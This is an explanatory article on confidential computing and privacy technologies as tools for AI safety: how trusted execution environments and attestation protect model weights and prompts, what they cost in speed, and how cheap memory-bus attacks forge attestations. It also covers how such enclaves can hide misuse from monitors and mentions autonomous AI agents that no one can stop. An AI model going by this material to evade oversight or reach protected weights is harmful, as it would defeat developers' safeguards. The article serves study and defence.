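# Confidential computing and privacy technologies as tools for AI safety

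## What are these technologies, and which safety problems are they meant to solve?

Confidential computing protects data while a computer is processing it. The processing happens in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine so that neither the operating system nor the people who run the machine can read its memory. The chip can also sign a report of the code loaded there, called an attestation, which others can check remotely. Confidential computing is one of the privacy-enhancing technologies, most of which come from cryptography and need no special hardware.

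Statistical offices, banks and hospitals have used or tried these tools to analyze records they are not allowed to share. Researchers in AI safety and AI governance now propose using them to protect powerful models from theft, keep users' conversations private, let outsiders audit a model, and check whether companies or states keep their agreements on AI.

### Data at rest, in transit and in use

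Data is at rest when it sits on a disk, in transit when it crosses a network, and in use when a processor is working on it. Encryption on disks and network connections is routine, but it doesn't usually protect data in use. A server ordinarily decrypts data before computing on it, which leaves a readable copy in the server's memory.

Help Net Security's *Privacy-preserving AI can protect your heart data, the bill is the problem* (2026) describes a heart monitor in which a patch records the heartbeat, a phone relays the recording, and a cloud service checks it for irregular rhythms. Even if the vendor encrypts the recording in transit and at rest, it is unencrypted on someone else's server whenever the service computes a heart rate. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, points out that a chatbot prompt also loses its protection when the model processes it. An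 administrator, or an intruder who has gained an administrator's privileges, can then read it in memory. According to *Confidential Computing or Cryptographic Computing?*, many data breaches happen while data is being processed.

Software alone cannot close the gap, because anyone who controls a lower layer of a computer can bypass protections in a higher one. The operating system manages the memory of every program that runs on it, and below it there is often a hypervisor, which divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. The Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry body that publishes the standard definitions, therefore reserves the term "confidential computing" for protection by a hardware-based trusted execution environment (TEE) with attestation. Its *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) explains that with hardware protection, customers no longer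 have to trust the operating system's vendor, the cloud company or its administrators. They must still trust the chip and its maker.

### The three parties to an AI service

A trained AI model consists of an architecture, which is the order and layout of its mathematical operations, and its weights, the numbers that it learned in training. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion of them. Whoever copies the weights and knows the architecture has the model. Inference is the running of a finished model on an input, and one can write it as

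y = f_W(x)

where x is the user's prompt, W the weights, f the architecture and y the answer. The processor needs the actual values of x and W to do the arithmetic, and it produces y in readable form. Methods for calculating on encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by a security firm and the developer of the Claude models, judged them too immature for inference at the scale and speed that AI services require.

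So everything has to be unencrypted on one machine, and the parties involved do not trust each other. The model owner, usually the company that trained the model, wants to hide W and f from the user and from the service provider, typically a cloud company, that runs the machine. The user wants to hide x and y from both the model owner and the service provider. The service provider wants to host the model while assuring the other two that it cannot see W, f, x or y.

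Sometimes one organisation fills two of these roles. A bank that runs a licensed model on its own servers is both user and service provider, so the model owner worries that the bank will copy the weights. A developer that serves its own model from its own data centre has no outside host to guard against, but it can still read its users' prompts.

Hiding the prompt and hiding the weights require separate engineering, and a system may do either without the other. Even when the cloud company cannot see a user's data, the model owner might, since it may have written the software inside the TEE and could have made it keep a log. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore include an extra, optional requirement that users can check which program handles their data and where the data goes. Without that check, users must trust the model owner. Cohere, a Canadian developer, says that neither it nor a cloud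 provider can see what customers send to its Model Vault service. Kerner reports that Cohere also plans to publish the serving software so that independent auditors can look for logging or leaks. Publication matters because a signed report of which code is running is of little use to customers who cannot find out what the code does.

### Input privacy, output privacy and verification

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) provides terms for describing these demands. It starts from the premise that people usually want to let certain others learn certain things from information and do nothing else with it. They seldom want to keep the information entirely secret.

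Input privacy means that someone can process your information without seeing it. For example, the postal service can deliver a letter in a sealed envelope without reading it.

Output privacy means that whoever receives a result cannot work out the input data from it. The United States Census Bureau deliberately added small errors to figures from its 2020 census, and some of the published data points showed people living underwater. According to GovInsider's *Privacy Enhancing Technologies pick up steam in public and health sectors*, the errors make it harder to reconstruct where particular residents live, while the totals remain accurate enough for planning bus routes or disaster relief.

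Input privacy and output privacy are easy to confuse, but a system can have one without the other. A United Nations guide for statistical offices (2023) describes a Boston Women's Workforce Council project that measured salary disparities without pooling the underlying payroll data. If only two employers had taken part in such a scheme and received a joint total, neither would have shown the other a single salary, so input privacy would have been perfect. But each could have subtracted its own figure from the total to calculate the other's, so the scheme would have lacked output privacy.

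Verification is the ability to check where information came from or what someone did with it. Trask and colleagues call the first input verification and the second output verification. For example, a signature on a letter shows who sent it, while a tax auditor who traces a company's payments to its employees checks how information was processed.

A method can hide data without showing what was done with it. With homomorphic encryption, a user sends encrypted numbers to a server, which calculates on them without decrypting them, and only the user can decrypt the result. A dishonest server could run a different calculation, and the encryption alone would not reveal it. Conversely, a public blockchain, which is a ledger that many computers maintain together, lets every participant check transactions by recomputing them, but by default everyone can also read every transaction.

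Privacy can also depend on verification. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who sends a medical question to an AI model over a perfectly private channel. If the program at the other end forwards its prompts to an insurance company, the question does not stay private. The user needs to know that the right program is running and that it really produced the answer from that question. A TEE with attestation is supposed to provide this assurance as well as secrecy, which is much of its appeal for AI.

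Privacy and verification usually conflict, because checking one fact tends to expose others. A barman checking a guest's age has to see the whole driving licence, including the name and address, because a date of birth cut out of the card would prove nothing. Similarly, an inspector checking one claim by an AI company may have to see the weights, the training data and customers' conversations, and then somebody has to oversee the inspector. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, hope that cryptography can let an auditor learn the result of an agreed test and know that it ran correctly, without learning anything else.

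### The families of technology

Six families recur in this literature.

- A TEE runs ordinary software on readable data inside hardware that shuts out everything else on the machine.
- Homomorphic encryption lets a server turn an encrypted x into an encrypted f(x) without decrypting anything.
- Secure multi-party computation is a protocol by which several parties, each with a private input, compute a joint result and learn nothing about one another's inputs beyond what the result implies.
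- A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, for instance that a guest is over eighteen.
- Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change a published result.
- Federated learning trains a shared model at several sites, each of which keeps its own records and sends out only updates to the model.

Differential privacy provides output privacy, and TEEs, homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation provide input privacy. Zero-knowledge proofs are mainly used for verification. Federated learning protects less than its description suggests because model updates can leak information about the patients or customers whose data produced them, so engineers often combine it with encryption. These technologies are often combined, though the OECD's *Sharing trustworthy AI models with privacy‑enhancing technologies* cautions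 that combinations remain hard to make efficient and usable.

### Four safety problems

"Safety" covers at least four separate problems here, and a technology that helps with one may do nothing for the next.

Someone steals a model's weights by copying them without authorization. The thief could be a criminal, a competitor, a foreign intelligence service or an employee. Training a model can cost billions of dollars, and a thief can run the stolen copy without any of the developer's safeguards. Weights must be readable during inference, and confidential computing uses a trusted execution environment (TEE) to limit who can read them then.

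Misuse occurs when a person uses an AI system to cause harm. Protecting the model's weights from theft does not prevent this, because the person can send requests through an account. Private inference, which runs a model so that the provider can read neither prompt nor answer, may even help the person avoid detection. Developers are now offering privacy and misuse detection together. OpenAI began a closed trial of Private Inference with a small group of companies in November 2026, according to the Russian-language report *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). Its companion, Private Safety Processing, checks requests for signs of abuse without storing customers' data at OpenAI. Anthropic has released a test version of a misuse-control system that lets corporate customers keep their own data.

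Verification is the problem of checking whether AI developers do what they say. A company may claim that it serves the same model that an auditor examined, or a state may promise to stay below a limit on the computing power it uses for training. Outsiders want evidence, but the developer does not want to open its files. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats confidential computing as a useful addition to the hardware that such checks would rely on. It mentions a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute ran confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes trusted execution environments (TEEs) as a promising way to check what work a chip has been doing, but one that still needs research.

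Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals that its developers or users intend. Allen and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car to show that verifying a computation does not solve this problem. The owner wants the car to stop at stop signs. A trusted computer can certify that a particular program received particular camera images and issued a particular command, but the certificate would be equally valid if the program drove through stop signs. Similarly, a TEE that works perfectly can protect a model's weights from theft and prove the model's identity to auditors even if the model has bad goals.

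Claims that confidential computing makes AI safer therefore need an object: safer against whom, or against what?

### Three views of their value

One view is that these technologies are useful security infrastructure, like good locks. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among areas of work on AI security. Three of the paper's authors work at Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, which wrote the inference paper with Anthropic, so the two papers are not fully independent endorsements. The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, is less enthusiastic. Its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) notes weaknesses and a lack of security certifications, but still finds the technology worthwhile as one layer of defence among several.

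Some researchers have a more ambitious aim, which is to use these technologies as a foundation for governance. Bluemke and colleagues envision a network of audits in which regulators can examine models without possessing them, and users can confirm that the model answering them has passed an audit. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) goes further and claims that TEEs and cryptographic verification already provide, or nearly provide, several of the functions needed to govern AI hardware.

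Others worry that the technologies obstruct oversight. Protections that keep out thieves and prying administrators also keep out the staff who look for abuse and the engineers who investigate break-ins. Supporters raise this worry too. Trask and colleagues warned in 2020 that some privacy tools could reduce accountability and so make money laundering easier. Gekker and colleagues list as one obstacle to deployment that nobody is sure how to respond to an incident without looking inside the enclave. Allen and colleagues add the danger of autonomous AI agents, built on decentralised infrastructure and cryptocurrency, that no one can stop.

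## How does a trusted execution environment protect a model and a prompt?

A TEE's hardware keeps other software out of a program's memory and produces evidence of which program is running.

### Sealing off the memory

A processor's cores do its calculations and keep the few values they are working on in registers. Most of a running program sits in memory chips outside the processor. The operating system and the hypervisor allocate that memory, so they can ordinarily read it.

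Hardware can remove this power by blocking access to memory. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a guide from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites ARM's TrustZone, which divides memory into two "worlds" and physically prevents ordinary software from reaching the secure one. Another common method encrypts data whenever it leaves the processor, without changing the memory layout. At startup, the chip generates the key and stores it in registers that no software can read, whatever its privileges. The hypervisor still allocates memory and disk space, but it can read only ciphertext there. It can also observe which addresses the program uses and when, and these patterns can leak information.

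Debugging tools could also expose the model and the prompt, since an engineer can normally pause a program at a breakpoint and read its variables. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore list disabling breakpoints, traces and performance counters among the basic properties of a TEE.

### Recording what the machine loaded

When a computer starts, a small program stored permanently in the processor loads the firmware. The firmware loads a bootloader, the bootloader loads the operating system's kernel, and applications load last. Any stage could tamper with the ones after it, so evidence about the application alone does little to show that the system is secure.

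In a measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before starting it. A hash function, H, turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that give the same string. The hash goes into a measurement register, which software cannot overwrite. Software can only extend it, by this rule:

new value = H(old value, H(component))

Suppose the register starts at 0 and the machine loads firmware F, kernel K and application A:

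m₁ = H(0, H(F))
m₂ = H(m₁, H(K))
m₃ = H(m₂, H(A))

If someone swaps K for an altered kernel, H(K) changes, and so m₂ changes. The final value, m₃, depends on m₂, so it changes too, even though the application is the same.

A toy version of the hash rule multiplies the old value by 10, adds the component's number, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. If the register starts at 0, components numbered 12, 7 and 5 take it to 12, then 30, then 14. Replacing the 7 with an 8 takes it to 12, 31 and 24. An attacker who made that change could bring the register back to 14 by using a last component numbered 92 instead of 5. With a real hash function, nobody can feasibly find such a component. A malicious kernel also can't erase its own measurement, because the bootloader hashed it before it ran.

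Measured boot allows any software to run but records what the machine loads, and another party decides whether that record is acceptable. Secure boot, by contrast, blocks any software that lacks an approved signature.

The register covers only what the designers chose to hash, so a setting or file that loads later may not be included. Gloria Z describes how Tinfoil, a company with a private AI product, narrows this gap. Its measured launch includes a small boot program and a commitment to a configuration file. The program runs first, enforces the settings in that file, collects attestations from the attached GPUs and adds the results to the report.

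### Signing the record

A remote user can't inspect the register, so the chip has to report its value in a form that the cloud company can't fake. During manufacture, the chip maker fuses a secret key into each chip. The chip uses this key to certify an attestation key, then signs the report with the attestation key. The chip maker supplies a chain of certificates linking the attestation key to the chip maker's root certificate. Gloria Z notes that without this chain, a verifier would know only that some key had signed some hash.

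Anyone who controls the maker's certification keys could, in principle, produce valid reports for machines that do not exist.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose an AI company rents a server from a cloud provider and keeps its encrypted weights in the provider's storage. A separate system, called a key service, holds the key to the weights and releases it under fixed conditions. The following sequence is based on the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, with the random number that Gloria Z recommends.

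1. The server launches a TEE containing a loader, a program that can decrypt and run a model. The hardware measures the loader.
2. The loader creates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private, and asks the key service for the key to the weights. The key service replies with a new random number, called a nonce.
3. The chip signs a report containing the measurement, the nonce and the loader's public key.
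4. The key service checks that the certificates lead to the chip maker, that the nonce is the one it just sent, that the measurement matches the approved loader, and that the firmware version has no known holes.
5. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the weights' key with the loader's public key and sends it. The loader opens it and decrypts the weights inside the TEE.
6. A user's app requests a report of its own and makes the same checks. It then encrypts the prompt with the public key in the report.
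7. The loader decrypts the prompt, runs the model, encrypts the answer and sends it back.

The nonce stops an attacker from answering with an old report, recorded when the machine was still running approved software. The public key has to be inside the signed report because otherwise someone on the network could forward a genuine report, attach their own key and read whatever came back.

The loader contains no secrets, and anyone may read its code. The model's architecture and weights arrive later as encrypted data, so one loader can serve many models.

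A service can use a TEE and still expose the prompt. In a common arrangement, the user's encrypted connection ends at the cloud provider's gateway, where the provider decrypts the prompt and passes it to the TEE. The weights stay protected, but the provider can read the prompt. The user needs encryption that ends inside the TEE, as in step 6.

A TEE also doesn't protect data once the program sends it outside. Gloria Z gives the example of a person who runs a software agent in a TEE on Amazon's cloud and verifies that it is the exact version they chose. The TEE works as intended, but the agent sends prompts over the internet to Anthropic's Claude model, which runs outside the TEE, so Anthropic receives them.

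The weights are only as safe as the service that holds their decryption key. The cloud provider's key service is the most convenient, since it may already be able to check reports from TEEs. But the provider has access to it, and so does anyone who takes over the AI company's administrator account. That person could change the access policy to give themselves permission, then decrypt the weights outside the TEE. The AI company can avoid this by running a key service on its own machines, but it must then protect the keys and check reports correctly, which is hard engineering. The third option is to run the key service inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret the two highest security levels in RAND's scheme for protecting weights as requiring this. However, some current TEEs have no permanent storage, which makes it difficult to keep a key through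 a restart.

### One program or a whole virtual machine

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect a single process and leave the operating system out of the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. This keeps the trusted computing base small, but early TEEs of this kind had little memory, and developers had to write programs specially for them.

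A confidential virtual machine runs entirely inside the TEE, including its operating system. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Existing software can run in one much as it would elsewhere, and Google, Microsoft's Azure and Tencent rent them out. In practice, large AI models run in confidential virtual machines rather than small enclaves, because a modern serving system with its GPU drivers and libraries is a poor fit for an enclave.

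Protecting a whole virtual machine enlarges the trusted computing base. The kernel inside the virtual machine can reach the weights and the prompts, so a flaw in the kernel endangers both. The companies whose designs Gloria Z reviewed try to shrink the trusted computing base by building an image with only a kernel, a startup program and the application. They leave out package managers, remote login and the command shell, because someone could use any of these to change the system after the hardware has measured it. They have to keep the kernel because the GPU driver needs one.

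*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers TDX more relevant to AI governance than SEV-SNP, arguing that AMD's attestation mainly covers the CPU. This difference matters less for work on GPUs, because NVIDIA's own white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), accepts either as the host for a confidential GPU. On AMD machines, it recommends SEV-SNP over plain SEV because SEV-SNP also protects against tampering with memory.

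Companies that run many services usually package them in containers and manage them with Kubernetes, an open-source system. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes Confidential Containers, which run each group of containers in its own small confidential virtual machine, so developers don't need to rewrite anything. NVIDIA acknowledges that the design does not protect against bugs in the application or prevent the operator from shutting everything down.

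### Bringing the GPU inside

Most of the arithmetic in a large model happens on GPUs or other accelerators, which have their own cores and memory. If a TEE covered only the CPU, the weights and prompts would have to leave it to be used. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two designs that address this problem.

In the native design, the accelerator has its own TEE. It receives encrypted data, decrypts it in private memory, disables its debugging features and signs its own attestation. The decryption key can go directly to the accelerator, in which case the CPU only forwards ciphertext and needs no TEE. Alternatively, a TEE on the CPU can decrypt the data and re-encrypt it for the accelerator, so the system needs two TEEs.

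NVIDIA's design uses two trusted execution environments, one on the CPU and one on the GPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe how the driver in the confidential virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU agree on a session key that an eavesdropper can't learn. The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, so the two exchange encrypted data through a shared area called a bounce buffer. Each message carries a tag that reveals any alteration, and both sides count the messages so that an old one can't be replayed. A newer standard, TDISP, lets the GPU exchange data directly with the virtual machine, but both the GPU and the CPU must support it.

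The GPU has a fused key and certificate chain like the CPU's. According to NVIDIA, its attestation service checks the evidence from both chips together before the virtual machine receives any model keys. This usually happens once, at startup, so it adds no delay to individual requests. A customer who relies on that service trusts one company to make the GPU, certify its identity and judge its report.

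Pattern Labs and Anthropic's other design extends the CPU's TEE to include an accelerator that lacks these features. The hardware may allow only the TEE's processor cores to communicate with the accelerator, or the operator may treat an entire virtual machine, including the accelerator, as the TEE. This design could work with more kinds of chip, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that it isn't fully secure because data travels unencrypted from the CPU to the accelerator.

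### How many GPUs can one TEE cover?

The largest models need several GPUs at once, and sources conflict on whether confidential computing supports this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, dated April 2026, states that confidential computing does not yet work across more than one GPU, while NVIDIA describes using it across eight.

The taxonomy took its statement from a paper by Petrie and colleagues, who also reported that NVIDIA had suggested adding this support to its next generation of chips. NVIDIA has since added it in stages. On its older Hopper chips, a mode called Protected PCIe places eight GPUs in one confidential virtual machine. It encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but not traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between the GPUs. NVIDIA says that leaving this traffic unencrypted improves performance. In *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on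 the company's developer forum, a respondent confirms that an attacker with physical access could compromise this data, though equipment for tapping NVLink may be hard to obtain.

The newer Blackwell chips can also encrypt NVLink. Nertney and Mandakolathur described this for up to eight GPUs in August 2025, but the software was not ready. NVIDIA's release notes that month listed the B200, a Blackwell GPU, only for single-GPU use. In another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user could not get the links working on eight GPUs and learned that support would come in a later release. A later post confirms working systems with eight B200s. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) then reports both inference and training on eight B200s in confidential mode.

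So the taxonomy's statement is out of date for a single server. Its wider point still holds, because training a frontier model takes hundreds or thousands of GPUs in many servers. GPUs in different servers usually exchange data directly, but confidential mode blocks this, so the data must pass through the CPUs at both ends. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the overhead this adds.

NVIDIA plans to extend confidential computing to a whole rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported the announcement in January, with the first systems due in the second half of the year. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims a single security domain across the rack's 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 CPUs. That would be enough to serve very large models but far too little for a frontier training run.

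### What it costs in speed

Asad and Grunseid ran the same workload on the same server with confidential mode on and off. Their firm, Confidential.ai, appears to work in this field, so they have a stake in the results, but they report the bad results along with the good ones. NVIDIA's figures are for its own products. In the table, a token is a word or part of a word, and throughput is the number of tokens the system produces per second.

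| Work | GPUs | Cost of confidential mode | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), 32 requests at once, 1,024 tokens in and 2,048 out | 4 B200 | 1.5% less throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
| The same | 8 B200 | 2.8–3.6% less throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
| The same, but only 256 tokens out | 8 B200 | 14.4% less throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
| Qwen3-8B on unpatched serving software | 1 B200 | 34–39% less throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
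| Training a 41-billion-parameter model with 16-bit numbers | 8 B200 | 13% more time per step | Asad and Grunseid |
| The same with 8-bit numbers | 8 B200 | 24% more time per step | Asad and Grunseid |
| Qwen3.5-397B, 14 combinations of load and prompt length | B300, number not stated | 1.0–7.5% less throughput | NVIDIA |

The arithmetic on the GPU runs at almost full speed. The losses come from communication, and mostly from two kinds of it.

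Confidential mode slows communication between the CPU and GPU. The CPU sends the GPU a long series of small tasks, and each takes about 3.5 microseconds to submit normally but 15.7 in confidential mode. In a test of a model with 9 billion parameters, the serving software submitted about 185 tasks for each step of output. This added roughly 2.3 milliseconds to a step that otherwise takes 4.5, and throughput fell by a third. Bundling the tasks removes most of the delay, and handling more requests at once shares it among them.

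The 34–39% loss has a related cause. Serving software normally copies each finished token to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one, but confidential mode makes the GPU wait for the copy. Asad and Grunseid patched the software to restore the overlap. With this patch, the loss on another single-GPU model fell to around zero in most settings, but was still 6.5% for one combination of long prompts and long answers. Users of unpatched software may therefore see a slowdown far larger than the headline figures.

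Encrypted traffic between GPUs is harder to avoid. The GPUs exchange a lot of data while processing a prompt, but little for each token of the answer. When the answer is short, the initial overhead is a larger share of the total time, which explains the 14.4%. Training requires constant exchange, so its overhead is higher than that of most inference. In their summary, Asad and Grunseid put the training overhead at 10 to 13%, but that range omits their 24% result for 8-bit numbers.

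NVIDIA advertises performance of "up to 98%" of normal. The figures in its table range from 92.5% to 99%, with the lowest for shorter prompts under heavy load. These results agree fairly well with Asad and Grunseid's, but both teams relied on much the same software fixes. Asad and Grunseid left out the time needed to start a confidential virtual machine and attest it. Even so, a provider whose service generates long answers would rarely reject the technology over a loss of a few percent.

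### What a private AI service must add

The AI company in the earlier example knew which loader to approve because it had written or audited the code. Someone asking a question from a phone has done neither, so she needs another way to learn which code the hash in a report identifies.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, Google's Private AI Compute and WhatsApp's Private Processing try to solve this for the public. Gloria Z, who draws mainly on the companies' own publications, finds a common pattern in which the user's app verifies an attestation and then opens an encrypted channel that ends inside the TEE. The company also publishes logs of its software, or ways to audit it, so that outsiders can check what the attestation refers to.

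Protection starts with publishing the code, as Cohere plans to do for its serving software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a narrower option in which only the model owner and the cloud provider can read the code. This protects the owner and the provider from each other but does not protect the user.

The server, however, runs a binary compiled from the source code, and whoever controls the compilation could add code that isn't in the published source. With a reproducible build, anyone can compile that source and get an identical binary with an identical hash. This requires developers to specify the exact version of every tool and library, and even then many builds vary slightly between machines. Some companies instead have an outside service, such as GitHub Actions, build the program and sign a statement of what it built. This is easier, but the user must also trust the company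 that runs the service.

Even if its program is public and reproducible, a company could run a different version to spy on one user. A transparency log makes this hard to hide. It is a public record of released software that the company can add to but can't quietly delete from. If the user's app accepts only servers whose measurements appear in the log, the company would have to publish the spying version's hash there, and researchers could ask for the matching source code.

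Routing is the remaining weakness. An attacker who compromised one server out of thousands would gain little from random traffic but a great deal from steering a particular politician's requests to it. To prevent such targeting, a goal Gloria Z calls non-targetability, the service has to choose servers without knowing whose request it is handling. Relays can help by forwarding requests without the user's network address, and the service can obscure other identifying details.

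The user's app performs all of these checks, and for WhatsApp or an Apple phone, the same company supplies both the app and the service. So the code that verifies attestations needs auditing as much as the code on the server. Outside review has already helped. The security firm Trail of Bits examined WhatsApp's design and strongly emphasized settings that could change the program's behaviour without changing its measurement.

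This much openness is difficult for AI companies because they regard parts of their serving software as trade secrets. A generic loader helps, because everyone can read it while the weights and architecture stay encrypted. But much of a company's advantage may come from the code that makes inference fast, and that code handles the user's prompt. Gloria Z does not settle whether auditors can vouch for a system if they see only part of it.

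## How far can the hardware's guarantee be trusted?

A TEE's guarantee can fail if someone gets around the chip's protections, the measurement leaves out something that affects the program, or the approved program has a bug. It also depends on the companies that make and certify the chips' keys.

### Tapping the memory

A person who opens the server can tap the connection between the processor and its memory chips. The TEE encrypts the data on this connection but not always the memory addresses. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues) shows how to follow a program's memory accesses by reading unencrypted addresses. The equipment for such attacks reputedly cost about $170,000, and some companies that relied on TEEs dismissed physical attacks as a laboratory exercise.

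In autumn 2025, two academic groups published three much cheaper attacks. Each uses an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and its slot.

Battering RAM, developed by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, is the cheapest of these attacks. KU Leuven says the device costs less than 50 euros and that an attacker needs only limited physical access to the motherboard. The attack works against Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4, an older generation of memory. The device behaves normally while the machine starts, then redirects protected addresses to locations that the attacker controls. According to The Hacker News (2025), the attacker can then corrupt encrypted memory or replay its old contents. On SGX, the researchers could read and write protected memory at will. SecurityWeek notes that the same team had broken AMD's protections a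 year earlier with $10 of equipment. Intel and AMD responded to that earlier attack with software fixes, which Battering RAM evades.

WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, also targets SGX on servers with DDR4, but it only watches the memory traffic. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that the attack took less than 45 minutes and under $1,000 of hardware. The researchers extracted a signing key and used it to forge SGX reports that Intel's verification software accepted. With a forged report, they joined a test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its data confidential, and received the secret seed that its members share.

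*TEE.fail* extends this method to DDR5 memory, which the newest servers use. Chuang, Seto and colleagues tested it on fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors, again for under $1,000, with second-hand equipment. The attacker also needs control of the operating system, which a server's operator already has. On the Intel machine, the researchers extracted the key that certifies its attestations, even though Intel's checks rated the machine as fully up to date. They could then sign SGX or TDX reports for software running outside any TEE. On the AMD machine, they extracted a signing key from a cryptographic program inside a confidential virtual machine.

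### Why encrypted memory still leaks

Both WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the fact that server TEEs encrypt memory deterministically. If K is the chip's key, a the address and p the data, the memory holds

c = E_K(a, p)

and nothing else affects c. Whenever the program writes the same data to the same address, the same ciphertext appears there.

Suppose a program stores each bit of a secret key, in turn, at one address. Someone watching the bus sees the ciphertexts 8F, 8F, 21, 8F, 21. He can't decrypt them, but he knows that the first, second and fourth bits are equal and that the other two differ from them. If he also knows that the key starts with 0, he can work out the whole sequence: 0, 0, 1, 0, 1. Real signing software doesn't expose its key this directly, but it does repeatedly fetch values from a small table, and the secret key determines which value it fetches. By recognising the ciphertexts,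 Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel key from a single signing operation.

The remedy is to mix in a number n that changes with every write, giving c = E_K(a, n, p), so that the same data written twice to the same address encrypts differently. Intel's early SGX chips for personal computers did this. But tracking these numbers takes memory and time, and Intel dropped the protection on servers when it raised the memory SGX could encrypt from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. *TEE Anchor* (September 2026) notes that Intel has discontinued the version for personal computers, partly because of its performance, and calls it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update, which changes a processor's low-level instructions, could not repair the encryption engine, so servers already in use will stay vulnerable until they are replaced.

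A mode that Intel recommends on its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors partly defends against Battering RAM by adding a cryptographic integrity check to memory. The check can help against attacks that redirect addresses. It would not obviously help against a device that only reads memory traffic, because such a device alters nothing.

### How a stolen CPU key defeats the GPU's attestation

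The theft of an Intel key also undermines the guarantee from a GPU in confidential mode, even though the GPU signs its own report. That report only shows that a genuine NVIDIA GPU somewhere is in confidential mode. To know that this GPU is attached to the machine that will receive the prompt, the user relies on the confidential virtual machine on the CPU, which collects the GPU's report and presents it along with its own report.

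Chuang and colleagues used their stolen key to attest a confidential virtual machine that did not exist, then presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. They did not have to break into a GPU or steal anything from NVIDIA. Their evidence passed the checks of dstack, a toolkit for running software in TDX, while the applications, including a front end for a language model, ran without TEE protection.

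A key service like the one in the earlier example could therefore send the key that decrypts an AI company's model weights to an ordinary, unprotected server.

### "Out of scope"

The chip makers do not dispute these results. Intel says, as it did in 2021, that its memory encryption is not meant to prevent physical attacks of this kind, and it did not list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel takes the same position on the newer attack. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations, for the same reason. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is exactly the threat enclaves are supposed to protect against. He describes the point of a TEE as separating the company that runs the chip from the one that secures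 it.

The chip makers' position is reasonable inside a large cloud company's data centre. The Ritual engineer describes Google's sites as having armed guards, biometric locks, constant surveillance and six layers of physical access control. An attacker would have to bring in the equipment, fit it to a live server and leave with the data, and several people might notice. A corrupt technician is still a danger, because the attack is cheap and quick for anyone who can reach the server.

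Customers in such a data centre still have to trust the cloud company, which confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary, but they trust it with less. They depend on the company to keep tampering devices out of the building, whereas without a TEE they would depend on every administrator not to read memory that any of them could read from a desk. The essay quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google and thinks that removing the need to trust the host was always a bad aim. She thinks the real benefit is that it becomes too difficult technically to hand over customers' data under compulsion.

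The chip makers' reply fails when the operator is the adversary. Some blockchain networks accept any machine with a valid attestation, so its owner can tamper with it at home for as long as he likes. A similar problem arises when an AI developer or a state has to prove to a rival what its own chips are doing. Gloria Z thinks it would be relatively easy for a state under a treaty to extract keys from the memory bus.

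For guards to protect customers, the attestation must also show that the machine is in the guarded hall. An ordinary TDX report shows that a chip is a genuine Intel product, but not who owns it. The Ritual engineer says he could run Google's published firmware in his basement and get a report that looks exactly like one from Google's cloud. Someone who steals a key from one server could therefore impersonate a server in a guarded hall.

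Several proposals would add the missing information. Intel has published a format for operators to sign a statement that they control a particular chip, but it is optional and the tools had not been released when the essay appeared. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) and *TEE Anchor* propose other ways for an organisation to vouch for a machine's location or custody. A stricter option is to keep a list of individual processors that someone has checked and accept only those. Each of these requires the user to trust an additional party.

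### Attacks through software

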